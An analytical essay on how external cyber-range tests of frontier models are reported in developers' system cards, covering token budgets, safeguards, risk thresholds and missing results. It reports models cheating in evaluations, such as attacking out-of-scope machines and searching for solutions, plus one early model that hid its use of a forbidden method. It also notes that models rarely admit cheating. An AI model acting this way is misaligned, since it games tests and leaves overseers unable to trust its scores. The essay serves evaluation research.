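A small token budget can make it impossible to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, no model finished the range until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, but would have finished in none with a cap of 25 million. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had only 10 million tokens, so their failure to finish is almost no evidence about their skill, though the number of steps they completed is still useful evidence.

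AISI and Irregular had studied the effect of budgets on shorter tasks in March, in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. ("Inference scaling" means improving a model's results by letting it process more text during the task.) Each organisation used some of its private tasks to compare models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both groups of models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

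AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, it suggested that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings, so doubling the budget again to 100 million would add about 5 more points but require another 50 million tokens.

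The study couldn't separate the model's contribution from that of the agent program around it, and it had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. It also found that the cost per success falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who can start over would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, so a score at a very high budget may reflect more spending than most attackers would choose.

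In the July post, AISI covered more models and estimated each one's 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes four times out of five. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also found that when a task takes a human twice as long, an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and The Last Ones, which takes an expert 20 hours, is longer than any exercise in AISI's narrow suite.

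GPT-5.5's results clearly show how a token cap can make a model look less capable than it is. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of AISI's six longest exercises on every attempt. AISI reported that without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

### What "still rising" means

Knowing that a score was still rising at the limit doesn't tell a reader how much higher it would go. McFadyen and colleagues measured the rise at the end of the budget by comparing the average score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

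g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The result is how many percentage points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept improving at that rate. A gain below 1 point counted as levelling off. By this measure, the scores of three of the five models examined on The Last Ones were still rising at 100 million tokens. The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which levelled off at a high score.

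The threshold is very easy to pass on this range. McFadyen and colleagues used five runs per model, so one extra step in one run raises the average by 1/160, or 0.6 points. That gives g = 2.1, which counts as rising. A model counts as levelled off only if none of its runs completed another step in the last 50 million tokens. So "still rising" can describe a model that was about to finish several more runs, or one that got a single step further in one run.

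Anthropic's April card says that Mythos Preview's performance kept improving "up to the token limit used" and that it is reasonable to expect more improvement with higher limits. OpenAI's April card makes the same point about GPT-5.5, attributing it to AISI, and gives the limits, which were 50 million tokens for single exercises and 100 million for ranges.

Anthropic's card omits the token cap, which readers need to interpret its warning. AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time. A reader who assumed a similar cap would think an attacker could beat the reported result for a few extra dollars. Doubling a cap of 100 million tokens would add roughly $400 to each run of Mythos Preview.

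OpenAI is also too confident that higher token limits would help. It writes that they "would improve performance", whereas AISI wrote only that it expected improvements for Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint later levelled off before the cap, so more tokens don't always help. Neither developer says how much performance rises with more tokens, but readers can judge this from the chart in AISI's post, which plots steps completed against tokens used.

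### Early versions and reduced refusals

Testers have to finish before launch, while the developer is still training the model, so they often get an early version. Their results usually understate what the released model can do, as they did with the early snapshot of Mythos Preview. But an early version can also behave worse than the final one, so it may cheat more.

If outside testers used a version that differs from the released model, the developer can promise a second test. In the biology chapter of the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested versions slightly different from the released model and planned to repeat its tests and report any differences. The section on AISI's network tests includes no such plan, but one is less necessary there because AISI also had a checkpoint representative of the launch version.

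A released model has two safeguards, either of which can hide what it is able to do. Its training makes it decline some requests, and separate programs called classifiers watch the conversation and can block it. In part of its testing of GPT-5.5, CAISI used the launch version and switched to the checkpoint with reduced refusals when it met a refusal. That procedure could have shown how often the launch version refuses to help with an attack, but OpenAI doesn't report a count.

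How far a result without safeguards overstates the product depends on who is using it:

- **Vetted partners.** For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored partners' use but did not block anything, so that defenders could work freely. The partners had nearly the same freedom as a tester, and the caveat hardly applies to them.
- **The public.** Anthropic reports that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, does about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 where they do. On skills like building exploits, Anthropic puts Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8. In Epoch AI's figures for CyScenarioBench, Opus 4.8 succeeded less than half as often.
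- **Someone who gets around the safeguards,** by tricking the classifiers or stealing the model. For this attacker the result is not overstated at all.

Mythos 5's range score overstates what a member of the public could do with the model if the classifiers catch the attack, but it is about right if they miss it. Readers need the safeguard test results to know which case is more common.

### AISI's study of cheating

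AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as an action that is outside the scope of the task or forbidden by the rules, and that the model takes to reach the goal by a route the task wasn't meant to allow. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Examples include searching the internet for a solution and attacking a machine that isn't part of the exercise.

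AISI looked at its capture-the-flag tasks, where no one had prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor, itself a language model, read the record of each attempt and marked any cheating. AISI checked the monitor against cases that people had found by hand, and warned that it misses some, so the rates are lower bounds. Every model tried to cheat in some attempts. The Decoder gives these shares:

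| Model | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training affect cheating more than capability does. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor may have missed more of their cheating. This makes the ranking of models by how often they cheated less certain.

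These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. AISI says that, as far as it knows, cheating did not raise the published scores. Its staff checked by reading the transcripts of all its published capability tests by hand. That is a strong safeguard, but readers can miss cheating. The models' own accounts are of little use in detecting it. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

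AISI also doesn't say whether it counts an attempt as a failure, drops it or repeats it after catching the model cheating. In June, METR found that this choice greatly changed its estimate of the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it dropped those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three reliable. Such a large spread is unlikely on AISI's single exercises. Even if every cheating attempt by GPT-5.5 had wrongly counted as a success, removing them would lower its overall success rate by only about 11 points, plus the effect of any cheating the monitor missed.

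Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Every Model Cheats* that cheating inflates reported pass rates far beyond models' real ability. They audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 challenges from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. Each model tried each challenge once under each of three sets of instructions, which ranged from no warning against cheating to a severe one. Their conclusion doesn't contradict AISI, whose tasks are private and whose staff check the transcripts, but a score without such a check deserves less trust.

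### Whether the cards mention cheating

The cards for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 came out before AISI's study, so they couldn't have cited it. But cheating in tests was a known problem by then, and the April texts could have included a general warning. This table covers what each says about the range tests:

| Caveat | Effect | Anthropic, April card | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 card | AISI, April post |
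|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score still rising at the token limit | Understates the model | Yes, without the limit | Yes, 100 million | Yes, 100 million |
| Early version | Usually understates the released model | Yes | Launch version supplied | Not mentioned |
| Reduced refusals | Overstates the public product | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Possible cheating | Overstates the model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

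All three texts warn that the token limit may have made the score too low, but none warns that cheating may have made it too high. AISI's public account has no warning about cheating, so the developers did not remove one from it. AISI may have seen no need for the warning if its staff had already checked the transcripts, but a sentence saying so would have been useful in both cards.

In the alignment chapter, Anthropic says that the final Mythos Preview still takes reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings, and that earlier versions did worse. One earlier version got the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, then took care that the answer it submitted wasn't suspiciously accurate. AISI tested an early snapshot. In the cyber chapter, Anthropic says this snapshot may have been less skilled, but doesn't mention that it may also have been more likely to cheat.

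In the April card, Anthropic mentions one correction to a cyber score. It reports a 100% success rate for Mythos Preview on 35 Cybench challenges, after fixing grading errors that had marked correct answers as wrong. It doesn't mention checking whether the model got any correct answers by cheating. This score matters little, though, because Anthropic considers the benchmark too easy to be informative.

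A developer can build such a check into the scoring. In the GPT-5.6 card, which also predates the study, OpenAI counts a success on ExploitGym only if a second AI agent confirms that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cyber tests. Such behaviour is a reason to check a model's test scores as well as to trust the model less.

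### One score, read two ways

Mythos Preview scored 3 of 10 on The Last Ones in April, with progress continuing up to the token limit. This result can be read as an underestimate or an overestimate.

The token limit may have made the score of 3 out of 10 too low. If two of the seven unfinished runs were near the end and still completing steps when the tokens ran out, a larger budget might have given 5 out of 10. If six had been stuck for hours and one had just completed a single step, the score would probably have stayed at 3. AISI's remark fits both cases. The May result of 6 out of 10 doesn't show which is right, because it came from a different checkpoint with the same budget. That checkpoint's performance had also levelled off, which is mild evidence that tokens beyond 100 million help little on this range.

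If one of the three successful runs relied on a forbidden shortcut, the score is too high. It should be 2 of 10 if the run counts as a failure, or 2 of 9 if AISI drops it. If all three did, the model never finished the range, and both Anthropic and AISI were wrong to call it the first to do so. At the study's rate for Mythos Preview, 7.8% per attempt, the chance that at least one of three runs included some cheating would be 22% (1 − 0.922³). A range run is much longer than a single exercise and gives more opportunities to cheat, so the true chance may be higher. OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions on an AISI range that AISI considered unsanctioned, so the problem isn't confined to capture-the-flag tasks. However, cheating would have inflated the score only if it succeeded and AISI's staff missed it.

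The first reading has better support, since AISI saw the score rising, whereas the second relies on a rate from other tasks and conflicts with AISI's review. A short table with one row per run would help greatly to settle the question without revealing how to solve the range. For the seven failures, it would show the last step the model completed, how many tokens it had used by then, and whether the run ended in a refusal. For the three successes, it would show whether a reviewer had confirmed that the model stayed within the rules. Measuring the size of any understatement would still require a new test with the same checkpoint and perhaps 200 million tokens. At about $800 a run, ten runs would cost about $8,000.

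## How much external results count in the risk verdict

An external result counts in a risk verdict if a different result would have led the developer to a different verdict. A developer can devote a whole section of its card to an outside test and still decide on other grounds, and it can also be swayed by a test that it never gives as a reason.

Judging how much an external result counted requires asking whether the risk verdict would have changed if the result had been more alarming, and whether it would have changed if the result had been less alarming. This test gives an odd answer when evidence overlaps. If the developer's staff and an external tester each break into the same well-protected system, removing either finding leaves the verdict the same, so the test gives neither any weight, although either would have been enough on its own. The external result is then a backup that would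 have mattered if the developer's staff had failed to break in.

Readers can't rerun a developer's decision with a different outside result, so they have to infer how much the result counted. They can check whether the wording of the threshold leaves room for the result, what reasons the developer gives, whether the result or the decision came first, and how the developer judged other models with better or worse results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also commits the company to publishing its reasoning for major deployment decisions, along with any other context that was "decisive". An outside result missing from that reasoning probably wasn't decisive, though OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes.

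### What the thresholds require

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model has High capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways to do this:

- automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets"
- automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

The word "including" comes before both, so other ways could count too.

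A model has Critical capability if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools but no human intervention, it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it must also have them during development, and must halt development until it has specified them. OpenAI uses both thresholds to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

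Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which has one cyber level, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches this level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of which covers cyber attacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic's April card goes through the same four risks. Cyber offence comes under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with a Californian law. Yet Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for regulation, includes cyber risk among four catastrophic risks that new rules should address.

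The table applies each threshold to a model that reliably finishes The Last Ones, AISI's undefended corporate range.

| Threshold | Would finishing the range meet it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, operations against reasonably hardened targets | No, because the network is weak and undefended |
| OpenAI High, finding and exploiting relevant vulnerabilities | Arguably |
| OpenAI Critical, zero-day exploits | No, because the range doesn't require unknown flaws |
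| OpenAI Critical, novel attacks on hardened targets | No, because the targets aren't hardened |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Only with a further estimate of total harm |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | There is no cyber threshold to meet |

The "arguably" depends on what makes a vulnerability operationally relevant. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI describes the weaknesses in AISI's ranges as common in production systems, so they are relevant in the ordinary sense, and the model finds and exploits them without help. But attackers have long had tools that scan for known flaws and exploit them. A model removes a bottleneck only if it does something these tools can't, such as working out which stolen password opens which machine.

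Google doesn't require the target to be hardened, so thousands of small break-ins could in principle meet its threshold. But a cyber range can't show how many companies an attacker would break into or how much each would lose.

None of these policies gives outside tests a fixed role. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Outside evaluations fall under "deep dives", which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can request if it wants more evidence. The group then makes a "holistic judgment", and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation. Google reviews external evaluations "as appropriate".

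### GPT-5.5 and the Critical threshold

By the time OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a High cybersecurity rating was close to a default. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quotes a December report in which OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach that level. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. The open question for GPT-5.5 was whether it had reached Critical.

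OpenAI reports that the model passed 14 of the company's own 15 cyber ranges. Right afterward, it attributes that result to the model's persistence and rules out a Critical rating because the model did poorly in other tests at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities.

The main internal test was VulnLMP, in which GPT-5.5 found credible flaws in well-protected software but never completed an attack. OpenAI treats a crash as just a lead. It counts a finding as stronger evidence only if the model produces something reproducible and a separate checking system confirms that the flaw affects security. OpenAI calls the VulnLMP result "important evidence" for a High rating and also evidence against a Critical one.

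That reasoning has a gap because OpenAI quotes the second Critical condition, about novel attack strategies, but its evidence is about new vulnerabilities, which belong mainly to the first. The framework's two examples of what can make an operation novel are an unknown flaw and a new method of command and control, meaning how an attacker communicates with the machines it has taken over. So a model that can't build zero-day exploits might still meet the second condition. A hardened range would be a good way to check, but AISI had none available in April.

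AISI's result appears in its own section, two pages after OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI reports the single completed run and AISI's view of it, but doesn't relate either to the threshold. A different result would not have changed the rating, because the targets were too weak for even ten completed runs out of ten to make the model Critical, and VulnLMP already supported the High rating.

OpenAI's other verdicts also suggest that the range result had little influence. GPT-5.3-Codex finished the range in none of five attempts, GPT-5.5 in one of ten by OpenAI's count, and GPT-5.6 Sol in seven of ten, yet OpenAI rated all three High. Other evidence changed between those models too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the range result.

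Irregular's assessment is harder to dismiss because it repeats the High threshold almost word for word. According to OpenAI, Irregular believes that GPT-5.5 "may remove some existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" because it automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real attacks. OpenAI's sentence combines the threshold's opening phrase with the second of the ways a model can meet it, and adds "may" and "some".

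The added words matter because a model that removes one bottleneck can leave another in place. Irregular still saw limits in areas such as operational security, which includes an attacker's ability to stay hidden. The finding is therefore a qualified yes to the second route and doesn't address the first.

It is useful for a tester to answer the question that the developer has to decide. But OpenAI would very probably have given the High rating without this finding, even though the shared wording makes the finding look like a reason for it. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High after Irregular found that the model solved none of Irregular's long scenarios and performed much like earlier models.

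OpenAI's argument also omits outside evidence that supports its conclusion. CAISI's experts saw only a "marginal increase" from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5 on tasks that included discovering vulnerabilities, exploiting them and choosing targets, which is a reason to doubt that GPT-5.5 had reached the Critical level.

The outside results may have influenced the safeguards more than the rating. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added protections against large-scale vulnerability research and against "exploit-chaining", which means linking several exploits into one attack. A range tests this kind of chaining. OpenAI attributes the new protections only to the model's advanced capabilities, so a reader can't tell whether AISI's completed run played a part.

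### GPT-6 Astra and the meaning of "hardened"

OpenAI took precautions with GPT-6 Astra before it reported any outside results on the model's capabilities. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and "expert assessments", but it did not say whose experts they were. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Testing by government agencies and safety organisations was still only planned.

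On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. It cited benchmarks and its experts' tests against a hardened browser and operating system, but didn't mention Irregular. In the system card two days later, OpenAI listed Irregular's work among the expert-led assessments behind its decision. The dates alone don't rule out that Irregular's results influenced the decision, because OpenAI may have seen them before 1 September.

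OpenAI's own tests matched the wording of the threshold much more closely than any range result did. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task). They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra needed 29 hours for its first browser attack and no more than 12 for the operating system. In a separate test on software resembling OpenAI's internal systems, where all but one of the flaws were previously unknown, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

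Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is compatible with OpenAI's verdict, partly because a model needs to meet only one of the two Critical conditions. OpenAI doesn't specify which one Astra met, but its plain-language summary describes the first, which is finding unknown flaws and exploiting them across many well-protected systems. That condition concerns software exploits and doesn't require an attack on a whole organisation.

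The targets and standards also differed. The threshold applies to "hardened" systems, while Irregular's negative finding applies to "fully hardened" ones, so a browser can be hardened and still fall short of Irregular's standard. Even with the same standard, Irregular might have needed the same targets, time and number of subagents to see a success.

It is less clear whether Astra fully met the first condition. The condition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes attacks that its experts considered complete on one browser and one operating system. The condition also requires that there be no human intervention. The experts didn't guide Astra's research, but they noticed that the first browser version lacked some protections and asked the model to try again on the official one. That intervention was small, and an attacker could give the same instruction, but it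 means the case doesn't fit the threshold's wording neatly.

Irregular's successes mainly support the "many" part of the requirement, because they extended to mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let someone read and change any data in a widely used cloud database system without logging in. The targets weren't fully hardened, but the successes show that Astra's skill wasn't confined to the two systems OpenAI's experts had chosen.

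OpenAI would very likely have reached the same verdict without Irregular. If Irregular had found nothing, OpenAI would still have had its own browser and operating-system exploits. If Irregular had broken into a fully hardened target, the rating could not have gone higher. If OpenAI's experts had failed, though, an outside success against a hardened system might have determined the rating.

OpenAI made the cautious choice by giving little weight to Irregular's reassuring result. Because of the Critical rating, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It would be worrying if a developer instead gave little weight to an alarming outside result because its own tests looked better, but OpenAI did not do this in either verdict.

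### Mythos Preview and a decision without a threshold

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, mainly because of its cyber capabilities. It did not base this decision on a threshold, and explains in a footnote that the *Responsible Scaling Policy* didn't require it. According to Anthropic (2026), a revision of the policy on 2 April, five days before the card was published, had clarified that the company could take measures the policy doesn't require, such as pausing development.

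In the section on the release decision, Anthropic says it chose a limited release "based on these findings". The findings come from what it calls "our testing", in which the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic says the same skill would be useful to attackers if the model were widely available. The introduction to the cyber chapter also describes zero-day discoveries before it discusses the restriction. Neither passage mentions the external testers' cyber range result, which appears at the end of that chapter under "Other external testing".

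Another passage suggests that the range result may have played some part. Anthropic writes that it gave the model to outside groups for tests in areas that included cyber, and "incorporated the results" into its overall risk assessment. It doesn't explain how, and the four risks it then assesses under its policy don't include cyber attacks, so it's unclear which part of the assessment would have used a cyber result.

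The range result may have raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment, which was very low but higher than for earlier models. At the end of the section on outside cyber tests, Anthropic mentions that the capabilities are relevant to "unintended autonomous behavior". A model that can move through a network on its own could do more damage inside Anthropic if it acted against instructions. This is a guess, but it's the most natural way to reconcile the two passages.

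Anthropic would almost certainly have restricted access to Mythos Preview even if AISI had seen no completed runs, because the model could still find new flaws in every major type of system Anthropic cared about. Ten completed runs would have supported the same decision. Later releases also suggest that the range result didn't determine who got access. In June, Mythos 5 finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the April count for Mythos Preview. Anthropic still released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with the kind of blocking it had planned in the April card for strong models on general release.

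The range result therefore probably had little or no influence on the decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Outsiders can be less certain of this than for GPT-5.5, because Anthropic's policy had no published cyber threshold to compare the result with. The lack of a threshold let Anthropic act on a danger its policy didn't cover, but it also meant that no outside result could oblige it to act under that policy.

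### Why low weight can be right

The best argument for giving external results little weight is that a test range of weakly defended machines doesn't distinguish well between models above and below the Critical threshold. A model that can break into hardened systems should complete The Last Ones easily, but many models that can't break into such systems may also complete it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones seven times, and OpenAI rated it High rather than Critical.

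A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that its new model is Critical, and that each result is as likely as the middle columns assume. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

P(Critical | result) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b)

Here, *a* is the chance of the result if the model is Critical, and *b* is the chance if it isn't. The values are illustrative, not measured.

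| Result | Chance if Critical (a) | Chance if not (b) | Updated probability of Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes most attempts on a weak range | 95% | 50% | 17% |
| Doesn't finish most of them | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| Builds a complete exploit for a hardened system | 90% | 3% | 77% |
| Doesn't build one | 10% | 97% | 1% |

On these assumptions, success on the range hardly changes the developer's view, while success against a hardened system changes it a great deal. Failure is about equally informative in both tests, so a weak range is much better for ruling out Critical capability than for establishing it. OpenAI could have cited GPT-5.5's nine unfinished runs as evidence against Critical, but VulnLMP had already made it likely that the model was below that level.

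Ranges will stop being useful in this way as models improve, because once most new models finish most of their attempts, developers will rarely see a failure, which is the informative result. A cautious developer also has a reason to act before outside testers report. On 7 August OpenAI tightened its security on the basis of internal tests, and it would have done so weeks later if its rules had required an external result first.

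### Why the thresholds may be too narrow

The defence holds only if the thresholds describe the harm that matters. A model that would fail against a hardened company can still seriously harm an undefended one, and by attacking many undefended companies it could do a lot of damage without building a zero-day exploit.

OpenAI partly accepts this. In its framework, it explains the High threshold by the danger of scaling up the number of existing attacks. Those attacks often succeed against weak targets, so it's odd that the threshold's first route requires reasonably hardened ones. The second route can cover attacks on weaker targets. OpenAI has also rated its main models High since February, so safeguards for High capability already apply to them.

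The larger problem is how far apart the High and Critical ratings are. GPT-5.5 completed the range once and GPT-5.6 Sol completed it seven times, an increase that could make a big difference to an undefended company. Both models were rated High, so the rating doesn't reflect the change. OpenAI can still strengthen its safeguards without changing the rating, as it did for Sol, but its framework doesn't tie that response to success against weak networks.

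OpenAI's high threshold for severe harm also makes weak targets easy to overlook. Suppose a successful attack costs a small company $200,000. An attacker would need a million successes to cause $200 billion of damage, which is far-fetched for a criminal group. At about $1,300 per success, the April estimate for Mythos Preview, running the model alone would cost $1.3 billion, and the attacker would still have to gain initial access to each network.

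Five thousand successful attacks would cause $1 billion of damage for about $6.5 million in model costs. For legal purposes, Anthropic counts $1 billion in financial damage as catastrophic, although a campaign of separate attacks might not qualify as one event. The damage would be half a percent of $200 billion, far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Google's framework has a similar gap. In April Google introduced "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, and created one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has none for cyber attacks, though it may add more levels later. A model that helps criminals rob many small companies could therefore stay below Google's only cyber level.

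*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes most developers' frameworks as ways to identify "extreme" cyber risks. For Astra, OpenAI built its catastrophic-risk scenarios around a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. A self-spreading exploit would hit small companies too, but none of the scenarios is a long series of ordinary break-ins.

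The argument for giving range results little weight is convincing for the Critical threshold. It is much less convincing as a reason to give them no defined role, because they are the most direct evidence about attacks on weak networks. A developer could use them to help decide whether a model reaches a cyber level below Critical, or to require stronger safeguards when a model completes a range in a given share of attempts.

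For Astra's biology test on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, OpenAI set an indicative threshold of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, though it acknowledged that choosing the number was difficult. The system card's section on cyber capabilities gives no threshold for any test, internal or external, so readers can't tell which outside result would have changed the rating.

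Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, would be a better basis for such a number than The Last Ones, because a model has to find its own way through a patched network, which is much closer to the second Critical condition. AISI's results with Astra came out three months after OpenAI had rated the model Critical, so they could only support that rating. The same result could change the verdict for a model that its developer still considers below Critical.

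## External range results that are missing from the cards

A card that doesn't mention an external range result is harder to judge than one that summarizes it selectively, because there may have been nothing to report. The card would look the same if nobody had tested the model, if the tester had finished a month too late to be included, or if the developer had received an alarming result and cut it.

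Each explanation would leave different evidence behind.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Nobody ran the test | A full list of the tests that took place, without the range |
| The result came after release | Dates of the attempts, or failing that the date of publication |
| The tester or developer withheld it | A later document that refers to attempts from before the release and gives no scores |
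| The range had become too easy | Earlier models that finished nearly every attempt on every range the tester had |
| Something interrupted the testing | A notice that testing stopped, or unfinished work by the same tester |

Publication dates are the easiest evidence to check, but they don't show whether a developer had a result when it published the card, because testers report privately to developers before they publish. Two explanations can also both be true, as when a tester stops work in July and a result that would have been ready for a September card arrives in December.

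Withholding is the hardest explanation for a missing result to establish, because an outsider has to show that the result existed before the card was published. That difficulty is a reason not to assume withholding whenever a result is missing. But a lack of evidence doesn't rule it out, because the people who could provide the evidence have usually signed non-disclosure agreements.

### Models that came before Mythos Preview

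AISI published its first range study on 16 March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both came out in February, so neither model's launch card could have cited it. AISI may have sent the companies private results earlier, but the study's publication date alone would be enough to explain why a launch card has no AISI range results.

Both companies covered these older models briefly in their April cards. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 card that GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 had not completed The Last Ones. Anthropic wrote only that no other frontier model had finished the range, which includes Opus 4.6 without naming it. Anthropic left out the average of 16 steps that AISI recorded for Opus 4.6, which would have helped readers see how large the "significant step up" to Mythos Preview was on this range. Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6 and completed the range in three attempts,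 while Opus 4.6 never completed it.

AISI's own post has a similar but smaller gap. Its text gives the average number of steps only for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Readers have to estimate the averages for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex from a chart.

The two companies probably weren't hiding these older results. A failed attempt on a range is reassuring, so a developer that wanted its model to look safe would have had a reason to report it.

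The public evidence doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.7 had failed The Last Ones range or not attempted it when AISI published its GPT-5.5 results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had by then scored Opus 4.7 at 48.6% on expert-level single exercises. It also reports that GPT-5.5 was only the second model to finish The Last Ones, after Mythos Preview, which means Opus 4.7 had not finished it.

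### The September cards

From April to July, Anthropic and OpenAI regularly included AISI's range results in the cards for their strongest models. Neither did so in September.

| Card | AISI range result | Other outside tests of attack skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Yes, without naming AISI | Sandbox escapes |
| GPT-5.5, April | Yes | Irregular, CAISI |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Yes | AISI's single exercises |
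| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Yes | Irregular |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Yes | Not compared here |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | No | Irregular |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | No | None |

The two companies are competitors and write their cards separately, so a single cause on AISI's side is more likely than each company deciding to drop AISI's results in the same month.

Anthropic reports four tests of attack skill in the cyber chapter of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and its own staff ran all of them. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 98.0% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it averaged 11.80 of 16 points, up from the 10.75 that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 in June. The other two tests are OSS-Fuzz, in which the model must find and exploit flaws in open-source programs, and ExploitGym, in which it must turn known flaws into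 working attacks. None of the four tests requires the model to move through a network.

Mythos 5 also beat Mythos Preview in the Firefox test and on ExploitBench, but AISI saw no clear gain on its ranges, so better exploit-building doesn't necessarily mean better range results.

The missing result also matters for Anthropic's risk verdict. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sorts models into two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives useful technical help with known attack methods but depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can conduct operations "completely and autonomously", develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but says it is getting closer to Tier 2. An outside range result would have been more useful for this verdict than for any other, because a range is the most direct of the usual tests of whether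 a model can carry out an attack from start to finish.

Anthropic still worked with outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get past the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, and the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker. An outside group also assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. But people with access to Mythos 5.1 for security work use it without the safeguards that the three companies tested, and the card has no outside measurement of what that model can do in an attack.

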